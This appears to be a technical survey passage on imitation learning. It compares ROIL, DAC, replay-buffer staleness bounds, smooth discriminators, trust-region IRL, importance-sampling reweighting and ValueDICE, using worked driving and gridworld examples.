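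The data contain one demonstration for each state: "stay" on the main road and "drive on" on the side road. Cloning copies both actions and recovers the expert's policy exactly. An occupancy-matching method estimates from the data that the expert spends half the time on each road. The expert's true occupancy differs from these frequencies by up to 0.417, so the expert's own policy matches the data poorly. A policy that turns off the main road with probability 0.083 at each step reduces the largest difference to 0.045, the smallest possible. If the true reward is 1 for each step on the main road and 0 elsewhere, this policy earns about 40% less than the expert.

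Extra copies of the same two demonstrations would not change the 50:50 frequencies or the result. In an adversarial method, a learner that already drives like the expert has a smaller share of side-road steps than the data. The reward step therefore raises the reward for those steps, and the next policy update moves the learner away from the correct policy. Doko and colleagues demonstrate this failure for LPAL, which matches occupancies by linear programming, and for GAIL, a widely used adversarial method.

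Their own method, ROIL, ignores how often each state appears. It considers the set $\Pi(D)$ of all policies that agree with every recorded action and solves

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi(D)}\;\max_{\pi' \in \Pi(D)}\;\max_{r}\;\big[J(\pi',r) - J(\pi,r)\big].$$

ROIL chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret relative to any policy in $\Pi(D)$, the set of expert policies that could have produced the labels. If every state has a label, $\Pi(D)$ contains only the expert's policy, so ROIL recovers it exactly.

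The problem involves maximising over the expert and the reward together. Doko and colleagues make it tractable by writing policies as occupancies and rewards as weighted sums of $k$ features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Agreement with the labels is then a linear constraint, and the worst reward always has all its weight on a single feature, with a plus or minus sign. That leaves $2k$ cases, each of which requires solving an ordinary planning problem, and one linear program combines the results. The method requires the transition probabilities, either known or estimated.

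ROIL has its own weakness when labels are missing. Suppose a car starts at a junction between a good road and a bad one, and all the demonstrations come from the good road. ROIL has no label for the junction and cannot rule out a reward that favours the bad road, so it takes each turn half the time. An occupancy-matching method would learn the correct turn because the expert is always on the good road.

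Doko and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses the frequencies as additional evidence, by allowing only policies whose feature averages are within $\epsilon$ of those in the data. The regret is then at most $\epsilon$ plus the difference between the data's averages and the expert's. That difference is small for complete expert trajectories but may be large for hand-picked examples. Another variant, ROIL-P, discards rewards under which the expert would do badly.

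Doko and colleagues tested the methods on a 40-by-40 grid with up to 10,000 labelled steps and ten random seeds. LPAL did very well when the states came from the expert's own trajectories. When a random policy chose the states and the expert only labelled them, LPAL and GAIL did poorly and did not reliably improve with more data. ROIL worked in both cases, though it was overly cautious with small data sets, and ROIL-P improved on it considerably. These are small problems with discrete states, and Doko and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

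The right method therefore depends on how someone chose the recorded states, and the state-action pairs alone may not reveal that. If the archive consists of complete expert drives, the state frequencies are evidence about what the expert wants. If someone selected difficult moments or had an expert label another driver's logs, the action labels are still valid, but matching the state frequencies would teach the learner to reproduce that selection of states.

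## Reusing the learner's own earlier trajectories

In adversarial imitation learning, every policy update makes the learner's earlier trajectories less representative of its current behaviour. Reusing them reduces the need to collect new ones but introduces some error into the reward.

### What a replay buffer saved

GAIL's classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. With equal numbers of pairs from both, the best possible discriminator satisfies

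$$\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)} = \log\frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

Several methods use this log density ratio as the reward. Its denominator is the current learner's occupancy, so GAIL collects new trajectories for each update and then discards them. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reported that GAIL could learn most of a set of simulated robot tasks from 200 expert transitions but might need 25 million transitions of its own. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) describes such methods as needing few expert samples but many environment samples.

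Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) keeps the learner's transitions in a replay buffer and uses them to train both the discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to separate expert state-action pairs from pairs drawn at random from the buffer. TD3, an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on stored transitions, with rewards computed from the latest discriminator. Recovering GAIL's objective would require weighting each stored pair in the discriminator's training by the density ratio between the current policy and the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy, and found that the algorithm worked well without them. With four demonstrations per task and ten random seeds, DAC needed on average a tenth as much environment interaction as GAIL.

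That was a large saving in 2018, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from reusing data in the reward step, because DAC also replaced GAIL's policy optimiser. A high score is not evidence of a good reward either. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so the learner can collect more of it by surviving longer. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5, using no demonstrations and no discriminator training, and still reached about a third of the expert's return on a hopping robot. In a task that the expert finishes quickly, the same reward encourages the learner to take longer. DAC therefore also learns a reward for the state after an episode ends. This works with old data only if the log records whether each episode really ended or the recording just stopped.

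### What the missing weights do

Without the weights, the discriminator estimates the ratio between the expert and the whole buffer. Suppose the expert spends 2% of the time on the shoulder, and the buffer holds equal amounts of data from nine earlier policies and the current one.

| Shoulder share, earlier policies | Shoulder share, current policy | Shoulder share, buffer | Shoulder reward from current data | Shoulder reward from buffer |
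|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 3.8% | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 2% | 18.2% | 0 | −2.2 |

In the first row, the car has just begun to drift onto the shoulder, and the reward hardly discourages it. In the second row, the car already drives like the expert, but the reward still discourages driving on the shoulder and may reduce it below the expert's 2%.

If the policy stops changing, a buffer of limited size eventually holds only data from the current policy, and the error disappears. In a buffer that keeps everything, the share of early data falls only in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

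Chen and colleagues prove that any mixture of past occupancies is the occupancy of some single policy. The buffer in the first row, for example, looks like data from one driver who spends 3.8% of the time on the shoulder. Without correction, the reward step is therefore right against a policy that lags behind the learner, and its error depends on how far that policy lags.

### A convergence theorem for recent policies

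Chen and colleagues limit this lag in two ways: they use only the last $N$ policies and they keep each policy update small. Each of the $K$ iterations of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add $B$ new trajectories to those of the $N-1$ policies before it.
2. Raise the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to the expert's occupancy minus the average occupancy of the last $N$ policies, then return the reward to its permitted range.
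3. Estimate the value $\hat Q(s,a)$ of each action, with a bonus for rarely tried pairs, and update the policy by

$$\pi^{k}(a\mid s) \propto \pi^{k-1}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\sigma\,\hat Q(s,a)\big).$$

This formula maximises the estimated improvement minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the previous policy. The KL divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum p\log(p/q)$, which is zero when they are equal. The step size is $\sigma = \sqrt{2\log A/(H^2K)}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Since $\hat Q$ lies between 0 and $H$, the exponent is at most $\sqrt{2\log A/K}$. With two actions and $K = 10{,}000$ updates, one update can raise a probability of 0.5 to at most about 0.503.

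Consecutive policies then differ in every state by a total variation of at most order $A\sqrt{\log A/K}$. Their occupancies at step $h$ differ by at most order $h$ times as much, by the lemma on how small policy differences add up. The last $N$ policies are on average $(N-1)/2$ updates behind the newest one. Adding up the error over $H$ steps and $K$ updates gives a total of order $H^2A(N-1)\sqrt K$.

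The full bound applies to the total gap between the expert and the sequence of learners, under the reward that makes this total largest. With $S$ states, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\max_r \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\pi^k,r) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^4S^2AK} + \sqrt{H^2SAK} + \sqrt{H^4A^2(N-1)^2K} + \sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{BN}}.$$

| Term | Source of the error | Effect of a larger $N$ |
|---|---|---|
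| $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ | Policy steps, including the cost of learning the transitions | None |
| $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | Reward steps, even with exact occupancies | None |
| $\sqrt{H^4A^2(N-1)^2K}$ | Shift between the last $N$ policies and the current one | Grows in proportion to $N-1$ |
| $\sqrt{H^3SAK/(BN)}$ | Estimating the learner's occupancy from a limited number of trajectories | Shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ |

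Dividing by $K$ gives a bound on the regret of the mixture of all the policies, provided the reward class contains the true reward. The theorem assumes unlimited expert demonstrations, so having only finitely many in practice adds further error. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for problems with linear structure, in which the number of features replaces the number of states.

For a fixed $N$, every term divided by $K$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, so the algorithm converges. If $N$ grows during training, the shift term divided by $K$ is $H^2A(N-1)/\sqrt K$, which goes to zero only if $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. Setting $N = K^{1/4}$ meets this condition and gives 10 policies for 10,000 updates and 100 for 100 million. Keeping the latest tenth of all policies fails it because $N$ then grows in proportion to $K$.

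### How many policies to keep

Only two terms depend on $N$. Their sum is smallest when $N$ is of order

$$N^\star \sim \Big(\frac{S}{HAB}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The best buffer size grows with the number of states, because the occupancy becomes harder to estimate. It shrinks with a longer horizon, which gives policy differences more time to add up, and with a larger $B$, which reduces the need for old data. The cube root makes the dependence weak, so doubling $N^\star$ takes eight times as many states. With a million states, 100 steps, ten actions and one new trajectory per update, the formula gives $N^\star = 10$.

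Chen and colleagues conclude that when the number of states is much larger than the other quantities, an on-policy algorithm has to collect about $N$ times as many new trajectories per update to reach a similar regret.

Two steps in the proof make the formula less reliable than it looks. The factor $A$ in the shift term arises because the proof bounds the change in each action's probability separately and adds up the bounds. Weighting the relative changes by the actions' probabilities gives

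$$\sum_a \big|\pi^k(a\mid s)-\pi^{k-1}(a\mid s)\big| \le e^{\sigma H}-1,$$

which does not have this factor. The best $N$ then becomes of order $(SA/(HB))^{1/3}$, so having more actions favours more reuse, whereas in the original formula it favours less.

The estimation term seems too optimistic. The proof treats each update as if it used $BN$ fresh trajectories, but only $B$ are new, and each trajectory enters $N$ successive updates with weight $1/N$. Over a whole run, each trajectory contributes the same total sampling error under any fixed reward as if the algorithm had used it once at full weight. Replay makes each reward update less noisy, but increasing $N$ does not reduce this accumulated error, which is part of the regret. Convergence doesn't seem to depend on the assumed reduction, since the error grows more slowly than $K$ without it, but the formula for the best $N$ does.

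### Small rooms and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in empty square rooms of 3×3, 5×5 and 9×9 cells, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. They used four hand-made demonstrations, five random seeds and a budget of 10,000 interactions. With $N=32$, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions in every room. With $N=1$, the on-policy version, it needed all 10,000 in the smallest room and did not match the expert within the budget in the other two. With $N=4$, learning slowed as the rooms grew. Values above 32 brought little further benefit.

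The formula does not predict this. A room with $n\times n$ cells has $S=n^2$ states, $A=5$ actions and a horizon of $H=3n$, so $S/(HA) = n/15$.

| Room | $S/(HA)$ | $N^\star$ from the formula, $B=1$ | $N^\star$ without the extra factor $A$, $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5×5 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 9×9 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Taken literally, the formula implies using only the current policy in all three rooms, and a larger $B$ would lower the values further. The formula omits constants that could explain the difference, so it can at most indicate how $N$ should scale.

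In a second set of runs, with a different policy update, $N=32$ beat $N=128$ in the 5×5 room, but the two were nearly equal in the 9×9 room. Chen and colleagues see this as support for the scaling. The support is weak, because the formula predicts that the best $N$ grows by only 44% from the smallest room to the largest, and tests at $N=4$, 32 and 128 can hardly detect a change that small.

The bound is too loose to be informative at this scale. In the smallest room with $N=32$, the shift term allows an average gap of about 126 per episode even with 10,000 updates, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can trail the expert by more than 9. The experiment also departed from the theorem by giving the learner the true transition probabilities and using policy steps about ten times as large.

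A second experiment used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, on three simulated walking and running robots, with ten demonstrations, ten random seeds and 100,000 interactions per run. Every version with $N>1$ did better than the on-policy version. Very large values of $N$ brought no significant gain over smaller ones, and the best value varied between robots without a clear pattern. All versions shared the same policy update, so this comparison, unlike that of DAC with GAIL, isolates the effect of reusing data in the reward step.

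According to Chen and colleagues, the algorithm also works in practice when it keeps every policy ($N=K$), though they can't prove it. This may be because the proof adds up the policy changes as though they all went in the same direction, while real policies often change a lot at first and then move back and forth around similar behaviour. Most of the buffer would then resemble the current policy. It therefore makes sense to try a few widely spaced values of $N$, starting with a small one.

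### Smoother and steadier rewards

Replay lets the discriminator train many times on the same pairs, so it can memorise which ones came from the expert. The reward then has sharp peaks at the demonstrated pairs and is almost equally low everywhere else, which gives the policy no direction to improve in. DAC counters this with a gradient penalty, a term in the discriminator's loss that discourages steep changes in its output as its input varies.

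The penalty keeps the reward approximately Lipschitz, which means that for some constant $L_r$

$$|r(x)-r(y)| \le L_r\,\|x-y\|$$

for any two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that leaving the discriminator unconstrained gave the worst results of all the alternatives they tried. They call the constraint necessary for the method to learn anything, at least on the modest hardware they used.

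They also explain why a steep reward is so harmful. The value function adds up rewards along a trajectory, so small differences between neighbouring states can accumulate, which they call compounding variations. Suppose transitions and policy are deterministic and together multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most $c$ per step. With discount factor $\gamma$, the values of two states at distance $\rho$ then differ by at most

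$$L_r\,\rho\,\big(1+\gamma c+(\gamma c)^2+\dots\big),$$

which equals $L_r\rho/(1-\gamma c)$ if $\gamma c<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a car that drifts back towards the centre of its lane ($c=0.9$), the value function can be about 9 times as steep as the reward. With a policy that amplifies its own errors ($c=1.2$), the factor reaches about 29,000 after 50 steps. A smooth reward is therefore not enough when the policy is unstable, and the guarantees of Blondé and colleagues also assume that the policy and the environment vary at a limited rate.

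Orsini and colleagues (2021) later trained more than 500,000 agents. According to Blondé and colleagues' summary, methods that explicitly enforce smoothness were always among the best, but ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well. Blondé and colleagues reply that these regularisers also encourage smoothness indirectly. There is thus strong evidence that the discriminator needs regularisation, but weaker evidence that this has to be a gradient penalty.

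A strong gradient penalty favors smooth rewards, so it may exclude the true reward from the reward class if that reward is steep, as it is at the edge of a ditch. In that case, the regret bound for the game no longer applies.

Smoothness does not solve another problem with replay, which is that a stored transition's reward changes whenever the discriminator does, so the value function has to be learned from changing rewards. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, point out that this can slow learning or make it diverge, and that uncorrected replay is not guaranteed to recover the expert's behaviour. Their method trains the discriminator once, before the learner starts, to tell the expert's actions from random actions in the demonstrated states. It then sorts each new transition into one of two buffers and gives it a permanent reward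 of 1 if the action looks like the expert's and 0 if it doesn't.

Old transitions stay valid under this scheme because their rewards do not depend on the current policy. Sun and colleagues report better sample efficiency than several off-policy adversarial methods on many control tasks. However, their derivation assumes a deterministic expert, and the discriminator trains only on states from the demonstrations, so its output is a guess in states the expert never visited, such as the shoulder of a road.

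### Limiting how far the policy moves

Even with a perfect discriminator, the log density ratio is only valid as a reward near the policy that generated the learner's data. Suppose each trip is a single choice between two equally good lanes. The expert takes each lane half the time, and the learner takes the left one 60% of the time. The reward is $\log(0.5/0.6) = -0.18$ for the left lane and $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$ for the right. A small step towards the right lane brings the learner closer to the expert, but the policy that maximises this reward always takes the right lane. Its KL divergence from the expert is 0.69, compared with 0.02 before the update.

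Arenz and Neumann, in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, remove the need for small steps by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The policy step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\log\frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)} - \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

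In the two-lane example, $d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are equal, so they cancel, and the objective is maximized at exactly the expert's 50:50 split. More generally, Arenz and Neumann prove that any policy that improves this objective reduces the KL divergence to the expert, however large the step.

The guarantee requires the exact density ratio for $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which uncorrected replay does not provide. If the buffer's average is 70:30 while the current policy is at 60:40, the step overshoots to 39:61, and the divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.024. Limiting policy movement therefore keeps old data closer to the current policy but does not correct for the remaining mismatch.

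The same change also affects whether the learned reward is useful after training. When the learner matches the expert, the adversarial reward approaches zero everywhere, so it can't be used to train another policy. The non-adversarial reward $\log(d^{\pi_E}/d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}) + \log \pi_{\text{old}}$ approaches the log-probability of the expert's actions, so training a new policy to maximise it together with the policy's entropy reproduces the expert in the same environment. Arenz and Neumann note that this reward typically does not transfer to different dynamics.

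Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also correct the reward for the limited policy step. At each iteration their algorithm, TRIRL, proceeds as follows:

1. Run the current policy, and train a discriminator on the new data to estimate the log density ratio $g$.
2. Form a provisional reward $(1-\epsilon)\,r+\epsilon\beta g$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of matching the expert.
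3. Maximise this reward plus the policy's entropy within a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy. The optimisation also yields a multiplier $\eta\ge 0$, which is larger the more the limit restricts the update.
4. Discard the provisional reward, and repeat the reward update with the smaller step $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$.

The new policy is then exactly optimal for the corrected reward plus the entropy bonus, because the restricted policy is optimal for a weighted average of the provisional reward and $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$. The previous policy was optimal for $r$, so $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals $r$ apart from shaping terms, which do not affect the optimal policy. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\eta=3$, for example, the corrected step is 0.05.

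In its reward step, TRIRL reuses recent discriminators rather than old trajectories. Each discriminator was trained on data that were fresh at the time, and its influence fades as new ones arrive. This is a safer way to carry information forward, but it doesn't reduce how much the learner must interact with the environment. Runs in Diwan and colleagues' experiments lasted tens of millions of steps or more, whereas DAC beat GAIL on its robot tasks within the first million.

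With 20 random seeds per task, TRIRL matched or beat the other methods on most of eight simulated robot tasks. GAIL with the same trust region did poorly, as did a version that averaged recent discriminators without the correction, so the trust region alone does not explain all of the improvement. Diwan and colleagues warn that too loose a trust region can prevent convergence, while too tight a one can make training prohibitively slow.

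They also froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In the table, 1 is the expert's score, and AIRL is an earlier adversarial method designed to recover a reward.

| Task | TRIRL, original training | TRIRL, retraining | AIRL, original training | AIRL, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

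On the hopper, AIRL produced the better imitator but the worse reward. A good learning curve is therefore poor evidence that the reward is good, which matters if someone wants to keep the reward.

### Signs of failure in training curves

The average learned reward is hard to interpret because the reward function changes at every update, and the average can fall while the learner improves. It is more useful to plot a quantity with a fixed meaning, such as the fraction of time the car spends on the shoulder, next to the same quantity in the demonstrations.

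It is also useful to plot the gap between the current reward's average over the buffer and its average over the latest rollouts. This gap is the shift error in the reward step's objective at that reward, and measuring it requires no extra driving. If the car is on the shoulder 3.8% of the time in the buffer and 20% in the latest rollouts, a reward that differs by 1 between lane and shoulder gives a gap of 0.16 per step, or 16 over 100 steps. A small gap shows only that the two data sets have similar averages under the current reward. A classifier trained to distinguish the latest rollouts from the buffer can also reveal differences that this reward ignores.

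The mechanisms above suggest what to look for:

| Curve | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator is almost perfect on its training pairs but much worse on held-out demonstrations, and behaviour stops improving | It has memorised the demonstrations | Stronger regularisation, fewer discriminator updates |
| The buffer and the latest rollouts have persistently different average rewards | The policy moves faster than the buffer turns over | A smaller $N$ or smaller policy steps |
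| The shoulder share swings above and below the expert's, about as slowly as the buffer turns over | The reward is reacting to past behaviour | A smaller $N$, which should also shorten the swings |
| Value estimates exceed the largest return that the reward allows | Errors in the value function are compounding | A smoother reward, slower reward updates |
| Episodes become much shorter or longer early in training, whatever the expert does | The reward favours ending or prolonging the episode | A learned reward for the state after the end |

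Other faults can produce the same curves. To test whether staleness is the cause, one can save a copy of the policy and the discriminator and continue training from it twice, once with the full buffer and once with only fresh trajectories. The second run needs enough trajectories to ensure that the result is not due to noise. If only the fresh-data run improves, the old data are the problem.

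## Reweighting old data to match the current policy

Old trajectories contain states and actions in different proportions than the current policy would produce. Reweighting the data can correct this, as long as the environment has not changed and the old data include some examples of everything the current policy does.

### Importance sampling in IRL

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. It is useful in maximum entropy IRL because the gradient depends on the model's expected feature counts, which have to be estimated from samples when the environment's dynamics are unknown.

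Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that half from trajectories of any known policy. They look for a distribution over trajectories that reproduces the expert's feature counts within a tolerance and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the trajectories of a baseline policy $b$. With features $f(\tau)$ and weights $\theta$, the solution is the baseline's distribution multiplied by $\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))$ and rescaled. Given stored trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ from an old policy $\pi^{\text{old}}$, and leaving out the tolerance, the estimated gradient is

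$$\hat f_E - \frac{\sum_j w_j\, f(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau_j)\big)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{b(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi^{\text{old}}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so they cancel and nobody has to know them.

In a 50-by-50 grid, this method learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten trajectories of random actions. A version of maximum entropy IRL that estimated the transition probabilities did not recover the high reward at the goal. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods came close to the expert's reward. Random actions are convenient data because they cover a much wider range of behavior than logs of a competent driver.

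Even when $b=\pi^{\text{old}}$ and the product equals 1, the factor $\exp(\theta^\top f)$ can make the weights very uneven. If each step in the lane has a reward of 1, a trajectory with 100 steps in the lane gets about 500 million times the weight of one with 80. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few old trajectories.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, deal with this by improving the sampling policy along with the reward. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

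1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to all the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward, a neural network $r_\theta$, on the demonstrations and the whole collection.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward, within a limit on how far it may move.

The second step reuses old data from $k$ different policies. If $q_i(\tau)$ is the probability density of a trajectory under the $i$th policy and $r_\theta(\tau)$ the trajectory's total reward, the gradient is

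$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau_i\in\text{demos}}\nabla r_\theta(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\nabla r_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau_j))}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(\tau_j)}.$$

Some earlier methods dropped the weights. Finn and colleagues show that this makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, so more data do not correct it, and that methods without the weights fail to recover good cost functions. They also had to add the demonstrations to the background samples when batches were small. Without the demonstrations there, the algorithm can keep raising the reward of a demonstrated trajectory that resembles no background sample, because the second term does not offset the increase.

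### Long horizons and effective sample size

To make old trajectories represent the current policy $\pi$, we weight each one by the product of the ratios $\pi(a_h\mid s_h)/\pi^{\text{old}}(a_h\mid s_h)$ over all its steps. Even if no ratio exceeds 1.1, the product over 100 steps can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

That is the worst case. Suppose the old policy takes each of two actions half the time, and the current one takes them 55% and 45% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. It reaches 2.7 after 100 steps, which is tolerable, but about 21,000 after 1,000.

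The effective sample size puts such figures into more familiar units:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of unweighted samples that would give an equally precise average. It is $n$ when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. For a large sample from the old distribution, it is $n$ divided by the mean squared ratio, so 1,000 trajectories in the two-action example give an effective sample size of about 370 at 100 steps and barely more than 1 at 1,000 steps.

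The ratio for individual steps is much kinder. In the driving example, 1,000 stored steps contain 980 in the lane, with a weight of $0.80/0.98 \approx 0.816$, and 20 on the shoulder, with a weight of 10. Hence

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(980\times 0.816 + 20\times 10)^2}{980\times 0.816^2 + 20\times 10^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}653} \approx 377.$$

This also equals $n/C_2^2$, where $C_2$ is the root-mean-square concentrability coefficient. When the data instead come from the unsteady car and the target is the steady one, 1,000 steps are worth about 830.

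The effective size of 377 applies to averages over both regions. Any estimate for the shoulder alone still rests on 20 steps. If the sample happened to contain no shoulder steps, every weight would be equal and the effective size would be the full 1,000. So although a low effective size is a warning, a high one is reassuring only if there are other reasons to think the data cover the target.

Weighting whole trajectories fails for the same two cars. In the version where both leave the lane with probability 0.01 per step, the old car returns with probability 0.5 and the current car with probability 0.04. Over 100 steps from a start in the lane, the mean squared trajectory weight exceeds $10^{24}$. The current car's stays on the shoulder last 25 steps on average, but only one in 17 million of the old car's stays lasts that long. Weighting individual steps can still work because the old data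 do contain shoulder steps, even though they contain almost no long stays.

Finn and colleagues use a mixture of policies in the denominator, which helps with trajectory weights. If the current policy is one of the $k$ policies in an equal mixture, the denominator is at least $1/k$ times the current policy's density, so no weight can exceed $k$. With equal numbers of trajectories from each policy, the large-sample effective size is then at least $n/k$, the number of fresh trajectories, so including old data does not reduce precision. For example, a buffer with nine parts from the steady car and one part from the current car has 3.8% of its steps on the shoulder. If the weights apply to steps, 1,000 steps from this buffer have an effective size of about 580, though only 100 are fresh. But a trajectory mixture requires the action probabilities of every old policy, which logs of human drivers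 do not include, and step weights require occupancy ratios, which have to be estimated.

### The change of variables in ValueDICE

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduces ValueDICE, an algorithm that compares the learner with the expert without computing weights or running the learner. The DICE in its name stands for "distribution correction estimation". ValueDICE minimises the KL divergence between the learner's discounted occupancy $d^\pi$ and the expert's $d^E$. The derivation has four steps.

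1. Write the divergence as an optimisation over functions $x(s,a)$, using a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^E) = \min_x\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The minimiser is $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$ plus a constant. Demonstrations supply the first average, but the second still needs the learner's own data.

2. Replace $x$ by a difference between the values of a new function $\nu$ now and one step later:

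$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the *current* policy would choose there.

3. Put this into the second average. Step $t$ of a trajectory has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in $d^\pi$, so each value cancels against the one before it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nu(s_0,a_0) - \gamma\nu(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\nu(s_1,a_1) - \dots\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

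4. What remains is a game between $\nu$ and the policy:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

To check the cancellation on the current car, let $\gamma = 0.9$, let $\nu$ be 1 on the shoulder and 0 in the lane, and let the car start in the lane. Then $x$ is $-0.009$ in the lane and $0.136$ on the shoulder. The car's discounted share of time on the shoulder is 6.2%, so the average of $x$ is $0.938\times(-0.009)+0.062\times 0.136 = 0$. The shortcut also gives 0, because $\nu$ is 0 at the start, and it doesn't require the 6.2% figure.

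The method therefore needs the expert's transitions, including the next state, and a sample of starting states. It samples $a_0$ and $a'$ from the current policy, without any new driving. The environment must be the one in which the expert drove. The derivation also requires $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$ to stay within fixed limits, so the learner may visit only what the expert visits, at comparable rates. If the expert never drives on the shoulder, this condition fails as soon as the learner does.

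For this reason the practical algorithm adds the learner's past transitions to both sides. With $d^R$ for the replay buffer's distribution, it minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((1-\alpha)d^\pi+\alpha d^R\,\big\|\,(1-\alpha)d^E+\alpha d^R\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Suppose the expert never leaves the lane, while the learner and the buffer are on the shoulder 20% of the time. The original divergence is infinite, and the mixed one is about 0.30. The buffer can be any age because it is mixed into both sides of the divergence, which is zero only when $d^\pi = d^E$. Uncorrected replay instead replaces the learner's distribution with the buffer's and leaves the expert's unchanged.

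In tests on simulated robots with one demonstration and ten random seeds, ValueDICE did about as well as DAC or better, except on a walking robot, where it finished slightly below DAC. In a small ring-shaped environment with demonstrations from only three states, it learned to return to those states from everywhere else, which cloning cannot learn. However, ValueDICE doesn't produce a reusable reward, because $x$, like other adversarial rewards, becomes constant when the learner matches the expert.

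### Does ValueDICE improve on cloning?

Kostrikov and colleagues also reported that ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning with a single expert trajectory and no interaction. This was surprising because, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better than cloning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Rethinking ValueDice* that the improvement did not come from matching distributions.

They argue that, without interaction, the objective contains only states from the demonstrations, so it gives the policy no guidance in other states. For $\gamma=0$ in a problem with discrete states, they prove that the cloned policy is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions, but they could not prove this for $\gamma>0$. For a related method, which minimises the total absolute difference between occupancies, they prove that the cloned policy is the *only* optimum when there is one trajectory. They conjecture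 that other adversarial methods also reduce to cloning offline.

Part of the original gap in scores came from how the cloning baseline was built. Li and colleagues found that cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. With a small penalty on the size of the network's weights, it nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE has its own regulariser and performed poorly without it. The original comparison had applied that regulariser to cloning too, but with a stochastic policy. Li and colleagues found that this hurt cloning considerably, so they used a deterministic policy instead.

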